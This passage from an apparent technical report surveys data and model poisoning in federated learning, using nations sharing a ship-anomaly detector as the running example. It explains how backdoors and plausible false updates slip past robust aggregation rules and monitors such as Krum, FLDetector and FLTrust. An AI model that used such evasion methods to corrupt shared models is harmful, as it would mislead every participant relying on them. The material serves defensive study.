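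The lower bound need not apply to a sufficiently flexible model. If one set of weights fits every honest participant's data, honest updates shrink and become more alike toward the end of training, so an attack stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best solution if the share of dishonest participants is small enough. They consider such a fit realistic for large neural networks. A shipping model that knew each ship's location, for example, could learn that long silences are normal off A's coast but unusual elsewhere.

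However, the theorem measures success only on honest participants' data. If B invents silences in waters where no other member has records, the model can fit every honest record perfectly and still learn the false ones. The escape also fails if two countries' honest records disagree about the same kind of voyage, since no set of weights can fit both.

### The cost to honest outliers

A coordinator that rejects anything unusual will lose country A's data along with B's. Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment with no attackers. They divided handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, unevenly among participants. The plain average reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, but three robust rules reached only 80 to 90 per cent because they gave too little weight to the participants with rare digits.

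They also designed an attack that exploits this weakness. In the "mimic" attack, the dishonest participants all copy the update of one honest participant, which gives its data too much influence. When 5 of 25 participants were dishonest and the data differed between participants, accuracy under the same three rules fell to between 37 and 79 per cent, while accuracy under the plain average stayed at 93. If country B copied country A when both belonged to the group, the coordinator might notice two identical updates, but it could not tell which was the original.

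One remedy is to average updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, so that the rule's inputs differ less. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that this reduces the differences only on average and can increase the share of inputs affected by dishonest members. If ten countries form five pairs, one dishonest country affects one input in five instead of one in ten.

### Secure aggregation and detection

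So far, the coordinator could see that the tenth country's report was unusual. With secure aggregation, the coordinator learns only that the ten reports add up to 43 hours, which could mean nine reports of 4.0 and one of 7.0, or ten reports of 4.3.

The dishonest country then has less need to disguise its reports. It could report in a single round the 14.0 hours that would hide its tankers, and the coordinator would see only the average rise from 4.0 to 5.0. A jump of that size might prompt questions, but nobody could tell which country had caused it. Spreading the change over many rounds would avoid the jump as well.

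Most robust aggregation rules compare individual updates, so a coordinator cannot apply them directly when it sees only the sum. It could reveal the sums of smaller groups instead. With two groups of five, it would see totals of 20 and 23 hours and know which group to examine. But smaller groups protect each country's data less, and a group of one gives no protection. Countries could also prove cryptographically that their hidden updates stay within agreed limits, but an update based on plausible false records would pass this check.

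Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, describe a similar difficulty in medicine. It is already hard to understand how a medical model reaches its answers, and they argue that federated learning adds a second layer of difficulty, "federation opacity". They also note that strong cryptographic protection can require more computing power than many healthcare organisations have. National computing centres probably have enough, so this conflict between privacy and detection is more likely among states.

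### What accuracy tests miss

A coordinator that cannot inspect updates can still test the finished model. The test can reveal a biased baseline only if the test voyages include affected cases and are correctly labelled. If one voyage in a hundred is affected, a random test of 100 voyages has a 37 per cent chance of including none. A test set from the other nine countries may contain none if only the tenth country's ships use the affected route.

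Labels are a harder problem because experts have to decide whether nine hours of silence was suspicious. Without a seizure or a confession, that decision depends on what is normal. If they rely on the group's past records, their labels can contain the same bias as the model.

Testing each country's version of the model before combining the versions doesn't help either, because countries A and B send identical ones and so get identical scores. Both would fail a test based on the other nine countries' voyages.

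Good average results can also hide large differences between participants. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) examines this with an attack called CollaPois. The attacker first trains a complete model with a backdoor. In every round, each participant it controls sends an update that points from the current shared model toward the backdoored one. When participants' data differ, honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the false ones all pull toward the same target.

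Lai and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the share of participants an attacker needs, based on the angles between honest updates and the attack. With their settings and little variation in the angles, the attacker needs about a third of the participants when the average angle is 57 degrees, but about a seventh when it is 74 degrees. In theory, therefore, more varied data make the attack much easier.

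Data variety had a small measured effect on the backdoor's success. The experiments used two datasets, one of short messages and one of handwritten characters, with thousands of simulated participants. When the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the participants, the backdoor worked 83 per cent of the time with the most varied data and 80 per cent with the most similar. Under one of the three training methods, it worked slightly less often with more varied data.

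The differences between participants were much larger. On the handwritten characters, the backdoor worked 98 per cent of the time for the most affected 1 per cent of honest participants and 32 per cent for the least affected half. Lai and colleagues ranked participants partly by how well the attack worked on them, so some gap was inevitable. But the most affected participants also had the data most similar to the attacker's. Among countries, the attacker's neighbours with similar shipping could therefore pick up more of the bias than distant members, at least if each country adapts the shared model to its own data.

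Statistical tests found no significant difference between honest and false updates in average angles, spread or distribution. A common rule for outliers had only a 3.5 per cent chance of flagging a false update. Two strict defences weakened the attack, but they reduced accuracy on ordinary data by an average of 25 and 62 per cent.

CollaPois requires several participants to work together and send false updates, so it does not cover one ministry editing its records. A government directing several member organisations would be a closer match. The experiment also shows why a coordinator should look at results for each country and each type of case, since an average can look good while some members have a badly compromised model.

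### How a disguise limits the damage

An attacker that stays within normal variation also loses much of its influence on the model. When Baruch and colleagues shifted 24 per cent of the updates by 1.5 standard deviations, the plain average moved by only 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations per round. This had little effect on accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. If one country in ten shifted its updates by the same amount, the average would move by 0.15 standard deviations per round.

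Small shifts can add up over many rounds, but only if the attacker does more than imitate an honest country. As long as B sends exactly what A would send, it has the same effect as A would. The baseline rises to 4.3 hours and stays there, because the other nine countries keep pulling it back. To hold it at 5.0 and hide the tankers, B would again have to claim an implausible average of 14.0 hours.

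Karimireddy et al. and Allouah et al. both proved that suitable methods can keep the error close to the lower bound when the share of dishonest countries is small enough. The unavoidable harm is therefore limited, and it shrinks as honest countries become more alike or the dishonest share falls.

The slow attack on the baseline went further because the coordinator's check allowed larger deviations than honest training would normally produce. It accepted reports half an hour above the baseline, but honest training would produce such a report only from records averaging 9.0 hours or more. A coordinator that knew how far local training moves the model could work this out and check whether any country's ships are really silent for that long. There is no such simple calculation for a neural network with billions of weights.

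The limit disappears if the detector learns a separate baseline for a route that only B's ships use. B can then hide its tankers on that route by claiming an average of only 5.0 hours there.

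## Aggregation rules that limit any one country's influence

Under a plain average, a country moves the baseline by a tenth of whatever it adds to its report, with no upper limit. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result stays close to the honest reports even when a few participants send something extreme. The rule also has to use the information in the honest reports. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a coordinator could be immune to attack by ignoring every update and always returning zero, but its model would be useless.

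Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the reports that an attacker must control to push the result as far as it likes. With ten reports, the breakdown point is one report (10 per cent) for the plain average and five (50 per cent) for the median. An attacker below the breakdown point can still move the result, but only by a limited amount.

### One crude lie and one plausible lie

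Honest countries will not all report the same figure. Suppose nine of them report 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.6 and 5.1 hours, which average 4.0. The tenth country's true figure is also 4.0. The table shows the new baseline in hours if the tenth country reports the truth, a plausible lie of 5.0 or a crude lie of 20.

| Rule | Tenth reports 4.0 | Tenth reports 5.0 | Tenth reports 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
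| Plain average | 4.00 | 4.10 | 5.60 |
| Median | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.98 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Krum | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Clipping at one hour | 3.99 | 4.09 | 4.09 |

To find the median, the coordinator sorts the ten reports and takes the midpoint between the fifth and sixth. These are 4.0 and 4.1 whenever the tenth country reports 4.1 hours or more, so that country cannot raise the baseline above 4.05 by lying. It also cannot lower the baseline below 3.90.

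To compute a trimmed mean, the coordinator drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other eight. If the tenth country reports 20, the coordinator drops that figure and the honest 3.1. The group has to decide in advance how many reports to drop. If it drops only one at each end, two dishonest countries working together could still distort the average. To guard against a government that directs three of twelve members, the coordinator would have to drop three at each end and average only six.

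When the model is a neural network, the coordinator applies either rule to each weight separately. It may use a country's value for one weight and drop that country's value for the next, so the result can be a combination of weights that no country sent.

Yin and colleagues proved guarantees for both rules on the assumption that all participants draw their data from the same source. They also showed that for some problems no rule can reduce the error below a level proportional to

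α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where *m* is the number of participants and *n* the number of records each one holds. The first term comes from the attacker and the second from ordinary chance. With ten participants and one attacker, the terms are 0.10/√n and 0.32/√n. Both shrink as participants collect more records, because honest averages then move closer together and leave a liar less room. National differences do not shrink in this way.

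The median and the trimmed mean can also have large errors when models are large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) examines their worst-case error when honest updates are assumed only to have a limited spread. This error grows with the square root of the number of weights, so with a million weights it could be a thousand times that of the best rules, which process all the weights together.

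### Krum

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole updates and selects the one with the closest neighbours. With *n* participants, of whom the group expects *f* to be dishonest, the coordinator scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest updates. It uses the update with the lowest score as the result and discards the rest. The guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2f + 2, so ten countries could tolerate three dishonest ones, again if honest updates differ only by chance.

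In the example, each report's score is calculated from its seven nearest neighbours. When the tenth country reports 20, the report of 3.8 hours has the lowest score, 1.71, followed by 4.0 with 1.83. The baseline is therefore 3.8, lower than if the tenth country had told the truth. A lying country cannot move Krum's result toward an extreme figure, but it can change which honest country sets the baseline.

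Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the updates it picks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the number of updates left out must be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of dishonest countries. If one country in ten is dishonest, the coordinator can average at most five updates and must discard at least four honest ones.

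### Clipping, noise and momentum

Norm clipping keeps every update but limits its size. The coordinator measures an update's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the norm exceeds a limit τ, the coordinator multiplies every change by τ/norm, which shortens the update without altering its direction. The coordinator then takes a plain average of all the updates.

With a current baseline of 4.0 and a limit of one hour, a report of 20 counts as 5.0, as does the honest report of 5.1. The baseline rises to 4.09, and if the tenth country keeps reporting 20, it settles at 4.11 after a few rounds. The limit has the same role as the allowed deviation *c* in the drift formula, so a country that pushes in one direction can use all of it in every round. But clipping needs no comparison between countries, so it can work alongside secure aggregation.

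Some versions add random noise to the average to mask any remaining influence. This works better against a single push than a slow one, because the noise partly cancels out over many rounds while a dishonest country's steady push accumulates. If honest training corrects neither, noise of 0.05 hours per round adds up to a typical error of 0.5 hours after 100 rounds, compared with 5 hours from a steady push of the same size.

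In their slides for *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) warn that the noise participants add to their updates for privacy also makes training more vulnerable to dishonest members. The noise widens the range of updates that look normal. They counter this partly with momentum, a running average of each participant's updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with "centred" clipping to defend against attacks that add up over many rounds. The procedure has three steps:

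1. Each participant keeps a running average of its updates and sends that. In a typical setting, the new average is nine tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the latest update.
2. The coordinator starts from the combined update of the previous round and measures how far each participant's running average lies from it.
3. It clips each of these differences to the limit τ, averages them, and adds the result to the previous combined update.

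Ordinary clipping limits each update's distance from zero, so it also shortens honest updates when the whole model has to change a lot. Centred clipping instead limits the distance from the coordinator's previous-round estimate, which avoids this problem once that estimate is good.

A running average that puts nine tenths of its weight on past rounds reduces random variation to about 23 per cent of its original size. If a country's figure swings by half an hour from round to round, the running average swings by only 0.11 hours, so the coordinator can set a tighter limit. But this averaging, known as momentum, does not reduce the permanent differences between countries, and a country that submits plausible false figures imitates those differences.

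Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that carefully designed attacks can also defeat newer rules based on clipping and filtering (*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*).

### Mixing updates before combining them

In bucketing, the coordinator averages small random groups of updates before it applies one of these rules. Suppose it draws these pairs when the tenth country reports 20:

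| Pair | Average |
|---|---|
| 3.1 and 4.6 | 3.85 |
| 3.4 and 5.1 | 4.25 |
| 3.6 and 4.1 | 3.85 |
| 3.8 and 4.3 | 4.05 |
| 4.0 and 20 | 12.00 |

The median of the five averages is 4.05. The averages of the honest pairs range only from 3.85 to 4.25, although the individual reports in those pairs range from 3.1 to 5.1, so the country that reported 5.1 no longer looks like an outlier. Pairing also lowers the breakdown point. Two dishonest countries can spoil two of the five averages, and three can spoil a majority if they are in different pairs.

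*Fixing by Mixing* describes a method that involves no random draw. The coordinator replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it, including itself. If the tenth country reports 20, each honest report becomes 4.0, the average of all nine honest reports, and the false report becomes 5.88, so the median is 4.0. If it reports 5.0 instead, the false figure enters most of the averages, and the median is 3.99 or 4.10, depending on how the coordinator breaks a tie.

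### Why a plausible lie gets through

A report of 5.0 hours lies inside the honest range, so the coordinator has no reason to drop it. Changing the report from 4.0 to 5.0 raises the plain average by 0.10 hours. It raises the trimmed mean slightly more, by 0.125 hours, because only eight reports remain after trimming and each counts for an eighth. The median rises by only 0.05 hours, mainly because two honest countries' reports happen to be close together in the middle.

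Attackers can calculate how far to shift a false update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes an attack called Min-Max. It chooses the strongest false update that is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, the two most distant honest updates are 3.1 and 5.1 hours, a gap of 2.0 hours, so the attacker can report up to 5.1. A single country would have to guess this limit.

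Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits a gap in the guarantees. Most of them ensure only that the result will be close to the honest average, not that the model will move in the right direction. For example, if the current baseline is 4.02, it should fall to 4.0, but with the tenth country lying, the median is 4.05 and the baseline rises. Such small errors matter most near the end of training, when the correct steps are tiny.

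In this example, the tenth country needs a baseline of 5.0 to hide its tankers, and none of these rules would let it reach that. A plain average would also prevent this if the country had to keep its report plausible.

### The cost to honest outliers

The trimmed mean includes the honest 5.1 when the tenth country reports 20, but if that country reports 5.0, the coordinator drops the 5.1 and keeps the 5.0. The more believable false value therefore replaces the value from the honest country with the longest silences near the top of the range.

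That country loses influence in more than one round. If conditions in its waters worsened and its true average rose from 5.1 to 9.0 hours, a plain average would rise by 0.39 hours, but the median and the trimmed mean would not change as long as the tenth country reported 5.0. The alarm line would stay near 8.1 hours, and the shared detector would flag an ordinary voyage from that country in all ten countries.

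Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules without any attackers. They divided colour photographs unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants, 25 of whom took part in each round.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan, which selects updates and then trims them | 81.1% |
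| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum did badly because it learns from one participant per round, and no single participant had a representative set of photographs. Trimming and clipping did not reduce overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy does not show which participants get worse results, and in the earlier experiments with rare handwritten digits, robust rules could be much worse for participants with unusual data. Phones are selected at random, so different ones are outliers in each round, but in a fixed group of ten countries, the coordinator would tend to drop the same ones every time.

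Whether this loss is acceptable depends on whether the group would rather risk accepting poisoned updates or discarding honest ones. A group that fears sabotage may prefer to lose some of what its unusual members know, but a group formed to learn about unfamiliar waters would be giving up part of its purpose.

### Are simple defences enough?

Researchers disagree about how much protection real systems need. Shejwalkar and colleagues made the first strong case that little is needed. Attack papers commonly assumed that the attacker controlled up to a quarter of the participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that a realistic attacker could falsify data on at most 0.1 per cent of phones and control the updates from at most 0.01 per cent, because controlling updates requires breaking into each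 device.

At those levels, even the plain average held up fairly well. On the colour photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6 per cent to 85.1 per cent with false data and 82.9 per cent with false updates. On a dataset of shopping habits, it fell from 85.4 per cent to 85.3 per cent with false data and 76.4 per cent with false updates. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Norm clipping, the simplest of the three, protected the model about as well as the others and required far less computation.

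They also tested slow poisoning directly, over 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of participants dishonest. The strongest attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and lowered accuracy under norm clipping by less than five points. The PoisonedFL attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded with a far larger share of dishonest participants, so the two results are compatible if the outcome depends mainly on that share.

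The study measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached during training with and without the attack, so it could understate damage done late in training. It also covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, though Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors more recently in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 participants, of whom between 1 and 10 per cent were dishonest, and picked ten at random for each round. They used six datasets of images, text and tables. In one version, all participants had similar data and equally reliable computers. In the other, their data differed, and some trained less or failed to return their updates in time.

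In the idealised version, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the realistic version, success varied widely between datasets and from round to round, and adding dishonest participants did not always make an attack stronger. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several participants did well when a particular share of participants was dishonest, but accuracy on ordinary records collapsed at that same share. Several attacks still succeeded often on colour photographs, film reviews and news articles.

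The edge-case attack was one of the more dependable attacks, staying effective on Texas hospital records while three others did poorly. Zhang and colleagues explain that it targets inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data, so few honest participants have examples that would correct the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies overstate the danger. But they used plain federated averaging with no defence, so their results show that attacks are less reliable under realistic conditions and do not test whether simple defences stop them. They chose this setting because it is common in practice. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they examined, only three offered a rule designed to resist poisoning. Flower, whose developer belongs to Project Tapestry, offers Krum and Bulyan, while PySyft, from Tapestry's later partner OpenMined, offers neither.

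### Poison in a small part of the model

In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit a weakness in how most defences compare updates. Honest updates differ a little in every weight, and these differences add up to a large distance over a whole model, so the defences can miss a big change to a few weights.

Suppose a model has a million weights and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. If an attacker changes 100 weights by 0.5 each, those changes alone produce a distance of √100 × 0.5 = 5. Combined with the normal difference, they produce a distance of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The false update is only 12 per cent farther away than an honest one, although the attacker moved each of the 100 weights by fifty times the normal difference.

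The attack uses a thin path through the network, which Guo and colleagues call the pill. It works in three stages:

1. The attacker picks a random unit in the first layer, then follows the strongest connections from layer to layer. The path contains one unit per layer until the last two layers, where it widens to cover every class the model can predict.
2. It applies an existing poisoning attack to the weights on this path only.
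3. It inserts the poisoned path into an estimate of an honest update. It gradually cuts the path's connections to the rest of the network, so that honest training does not interfere with it, and rescales the update to resemble honest ones in both distance and direction.

Guo and colleagues added this method to four older attacks and tested them against eight defences and the plain average. The next table gives each rule's error rate under the most harmful of the four attacks. The task was to classify pictures of clothing, five of the 50 participants were dishonest, and the participants' data differed.

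| Rule | No attack | Original attack | With the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11.1% | 90.9% | 52.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.3% | 14.2% | 45.5% |
| Median | 14.0% | 17.3% | 41.5% |
| Bulyan | 11.3% | 16.6% | 18.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 14.5% | 18.4% |

The pill made little difference to the error under the trimmed mean but tripled it under Multi-Krum. The two rules work differently, which may partly explain this result: Multi-Krum compares whole updates, while the trimmed mean checks each weight separately. This cannot be the full explanation, because the median also checks each weight separately and did almost as badly as Multi-Krum. When the number of dishonest participants doubled to ten, the highest error under the trimmed mean rose to 37.6 per cent.

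The claim that the method gets past eight defences is true in the sense that it raised the error under each, but the increases varied widely. On colour photographs, with six of 30 participants dishonest and data that differed between participants, the error rose from 49 to 90 per cent under Multi-Krum. Under DnC, a rule that finds the direction in which updates vary most, it rose from 46 to 58 per cent at worst.

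A strategic nation would need to adapt the published attack, which requires false updates and makes the model worse in general. The attack also works better with several dishonest participants, who pool their honest updates to estimate what a normal one looks like. The attacker can do more extra training as their number grows. A country acting alone would have only its own data to work from.

### Ten participants instead of millions

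The reassuring results depend heavily on random selection. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' test with 1,000 participants, a dishonest share of 0.1 per cent is one participant, which the coordinator would pick for about one round in 40. The others can repair the damage in the rounds between. A country in a group of ten takes part in every round, so the others have no rounds without it in which to repair the damage.

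Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation to show that attack papers are unrealistic. If a coordinator picks a tenth of the participants at random each round, a given participant has a 0.001 per cent chance of being picked for five particular rounds in a row. Even with 10 per cent of participants dishonest, random selection in their experiment would leave about a third of the rounds without any attacker. But the assumption they criticise, a fixed attacker that is always present, describes a group of states quite well, because member states take part in every round.

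Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that false data had no effect in a simulation with 50 institutions, even under a plain average. The false data came from some of the institutions' customers, while the institutions themselves were honest. They thought an attack by an institution was unlikely because it would risk breaking a contract or committing a crime. A government may face weaker legal consequences than a bank, and it controls the institution that does the training. The result is therefore some evidence about the risk from careless or deceived members, but little about the risk from dishonest ones.

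The tests with larger dishonest shares are more relevant. Norm clipping withstood false data when few participants were dishonest, but the attacks became effective when the share reached 10 per cent. At that share, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on handwritten characters than norm clipping, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee. The simple defences therefore began to fail in these experiments at about the equivalent of one country in ten, although the attackers were many participants working together.

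Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the lone attacker studied by Bhagoji and colleagues could make the model misclassify one chosen input every time when updates were combined by a plain average. This is closer to the case of a state that wants one kind of voyage to pass, but the attacker sent false updates and needed only one input misclassified, not a whole class of inputs.

Small groups have some advantages. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 phones and 45 for ten countries. A small group can therefore use rules that would be too slow for a phone company, and could run several to see where their results differ. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, limiting how much data each participant may contribute was very effective against false data. A group that gives its members equal weights already has the strictest form of this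 limit.

Ten reports give a coordinator little evidence of what normal variation looks like, and aggregation rules tolerate fewer dishonest members when the honest members' reports differ from one another.

The effect of robust rules is clearest on a route that only one country's ships use. The other nine countries have no records of it, so their updates leave the weights for that route almost unchanged. The median and the trimmed mean therefore return almost no change, whatever the tenth country sends. This would stop country B from using such a route to hide its tankers, but it would also stop country A from teaching the others about piracy off its coast. In a real network, many routes share the same weights, so the effect would be less clear-cut. With a plain average, both countries would get their figures into the shared model after enough rounds.

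## Watching contributors over time and undoing damage

Most of the rules in the previous section use only the current round's updates. A coordinator that works with ten known countries can also keep every update, compare it with that country's earlier updates, and check it against data from a trusted source. Most of these methods do not work with secure aggregation because the coordinator has to see each country's individual update.

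### Similarity between participants

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed FoolsGold, a defence against attackers that work together. They reasoned that honest participants send different updates because they hold different data, while fake participants controlled by one attacker send similar updates because they serve the same goal. FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over all rounds and measures the angle between every pair of totals. The smaller the angle between a participant's total and its closest match, the less weight that participant's updates get.

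In one test, ten honest participants each held images of a different handwritten digit. With plain averaging, one dishonest participant that labelled 1s as 7s caused the model to misread 36 per cent of the 1s. Two dishonest participants raised this to 96 per cent, because they outnumbered the only honest participant with correctly labelled 1s. FoolsGold stopped the attack even when 990 fake participants joined the ten honest ones.

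FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there is no partner whose updates resemble the attacker's. In a test on network traffic with one attacker, it penalised an honest participant for collusion. The main tests ran with its memory of earlier rounds switched off, so they mostly show how well it works with one round's updates.

A country acting alone would therefore escape FoolsGold. Its updates might even gain weight, because two honest neighbours with similar shipping could look like colluders. The method is better suited to catching a government that directs three of twelve members. Even then, Fung and colleagues describe how two fake participants can evade it by adding opposite random noise to their updates, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged.

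### Consistency over time

*FLDetector* (2022) checks each participant against its own past. An attacker who makes up its updates may not react to changes in the shared model as somebody training on real data would. The coordinator therefore predicts each update from earlier ones:

predicted update = last update + H × change in the shared model

The coordinator uses stored models and updates to estimate *H*, which describes how updates respond when the model changes. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), the coordinator then measures the distance between each participant's actual update and the predicted one, sorts the participants into two groups, and treats the group with the larger distances as malicious. FLDetector removes that group and restarts training.

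A ministry that edits its records would pass this test. Suppose its false records average 7.0 hours and each round of local training closes a tenth of the gap between the baseline and that average. The country's update is +0.300 hours when the baseline is 4.0. If the baseline rises to 4.03, the coordinator predicts +0.297, and the country sends exactly that because its computing centre trains on the false records. Even a country that ignores its data and always sends +0.5 hours would be hard to catch. It moves the baseline by 0.05 per round, so the coordinator predicts +0.495 for the next round, and chance variation would hide the difference.

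The PoisonedFL attack defeated this defence with highly consistent updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector also often failed to identify attackers when participants' data differed. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often wrongly flag honest participants, especially when attackers with different aims are active at once.

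*Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) compares short and long histories of updates to separate malicious participants from unreliable ones. Gupta et al. report that the method works when up to 47.5 per cent of participants are malicious and 10 per cent unreliable. When the participant is a state, however, malicious and unreliable behaviour may differ only in motive, which a history of updates does not reveal.

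Gaps in the history are another practical problem. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) used a history-based detector as a baseline and had to fill each missed round with the participant's most recent update. A site that often drops out would look steadier than it is.

A coordinator can turn any of these signals into a reputation for each country. For example, it could score each update from 0 to 1 and set the country's reputation to nine tenths of its old value plus a tenth of the new score. A country with a perfect record would need seven scores of zero in a row to fall below 0.5, so it could earn a good reputation and then send several bad updates before losing it. If a ministry's false records produced ordinary-looking updates, the poisoning would not lower the country's reputation.

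### Comparison with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a small clean dataset of its own. In every round it trains on these data and uses the resulting update as a reference:

1. It measures the angle between each participant's update and the reference. The trust score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Anything that points the opposite way also gets 0.
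2. It scales every update to the length of the reference, so that no participant gains influence by sending a large one.
3. It averages the scaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the shipping detector has two weights, one for traffic in general and one for the tankers' route. The reference update is (1, 0), and nine countries send the same. The tenth sends (4, 3), which has length 5 and a trust score of 4/5 = 0.8. Scaling it to the reference's length gives (0.8, 0.6), and the weighted average moves the second weight by 0.8 × 0.6 / 9.8, or about 0.05. A plain average would have moved it by 0.3. FLTrust cuts the shift to about a sixth, but the country can repeat it in the next round.

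If the trusted data include voyages on the tankers' route, the reference begins to point against the drift as the bias grows, and the dishonest country's score drops. Without such voyages, nothing in the reference opposes the drift.

FLTrust performed well in tests with only 100 trusted examples. On colour photographs, with 20 of 100 participants dishonest, the most harmful attack on the trimmed mean raised its error from 24 to 72 per cent. FLTrust's error rose only from 18 to 20 per cent, even under an attack designed against it. On one version of the handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood existing attacks when 90 per cent of participants were dishonest. But participants in these tests exchanged results after every local step. National computing centres would train for much longer between exchanges, so their honest updates might point in more varied directions.

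Cao and colleagues also skewed the trusted set toward one of the ten kinds of photograph:

| Share of trusted set from one class | Error without attack | Error under the attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

Badly skewed reference data ruined the model even without an attacker, so the choice of trusted data could become the main dispute among states. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company ask its employees to create and label a clean set, but an alliance has no employees whom every member trusts equally. In the one-number detector, whoever picks the trusted voyages practically sets the baseline. If those voyages average 4.0 hours, every report above the baseline scores zero as soon as the baseline passes 4.0, including country A's true 7.0.

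It can be easier to get a reference from clean data the provider already has, or from public data. The provider in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) had already trained the first stage of an image model on clean data, and kept 1,000 of those images to run FLTrust during the shared stage. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a reference model on a public dataset, and a second model to audit updates, for tasks such as classifying heart recordings. A shipping group could use public position records in the same way, if they cover the waters in dispute.

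SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, generates its reference data from past shared models, so the group doesn't have to agree on whose data to trust. But a slow attack shifts the shared models, so the reference data would probably shift with them.

### A profile learned in safe rounds

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses early rounds as the reference. The coordinator assumes nobody is attacking for the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. It compares the directions of the updates to the model's last layer, sorts participants into two clusters, and assumes the larger and denser one is honest. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in that cluster. In later rounds, it accepts an update only if its score lies within a set number of standard deviations of that mean.

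The experiments simulated 50 participants with differing data, half of them active in each round. The attackers flipped labels and joined only after the safe rounds. On one of two network traffic datasets, with five safe rounds and a tenth of participants dishonest, the model trained with GShield recognised 88 per cent of the cases the attackers targeted, compared with 80 per cent for the best other defence. With a quarter dishonest, GShield still reached 77 per cent, while the other defences fell below 2 per cent. The advantage was much smaller on clothing images, where GShield reached 92 per cent with a quarter dishonest and the others between 81 and 89 per cent. The paper claims a 412 per cent improvement there, which does not fit these figures.

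A fixed profile has one strength against a slow attack: a country that starts honestly cannot shift the profile as its behaviour drifts. But a member state takes part from the first round, so it can falsify its records from the start. Its updates then either help to define normal behaviour or fall into the smaller cluster, where country A's honest updates may also end up. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave for future work both updating the profile and dealing with attackers that adapt to it.

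### How long a small push takes to detect

Engineers have an old method for noticing small, lasting changes in noisy measurements, the cumulative sum. The coordinator keeps a running total for each country:

total(t) = max(0, total(t−1) + report − honest level − s/2)

where *s* is the size of shift it wants to catch. When the total passes a chosen limit, it raises an alarm. Chance variation tends to cancel out and send the total back to zero, while a steady push makes it climb. Suppose the honest level is 4.0 hours, *s* is 0.5, and a country reports 4.5, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.4. The total goes to 0.25, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, although every report would pass a check that allows half an hour of deviation.

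A lower limit catches shifts sooner but causes more false alarms. If *G* is the average number of rounds between false alarms that the group will tolerate, and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise, the expected delay is about

2σ² ln(G) / s²

Under the formula, halving the push quadruples the delay. With *G* at 1,000, the delay is 14 rounds for a push of one σ and about 1,380 for a tenth of σ. The second figure is too high, because a false alarm would on average come sooner. The formula works only when the delay is short compared with *G*. A closer approximation gives about 10 rounds for the larger push and 240 for the smaller one.

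The next table applies this to a country whose update normally varies by half an hour from round to round. The coordinator has tuned the monitor to the size of the push, and the last column applies only if nothing pulls the baseline back.

| Push per round | Delay by the formula | Closer estimate | Rise in baseline by then |
|---|---|---|---|
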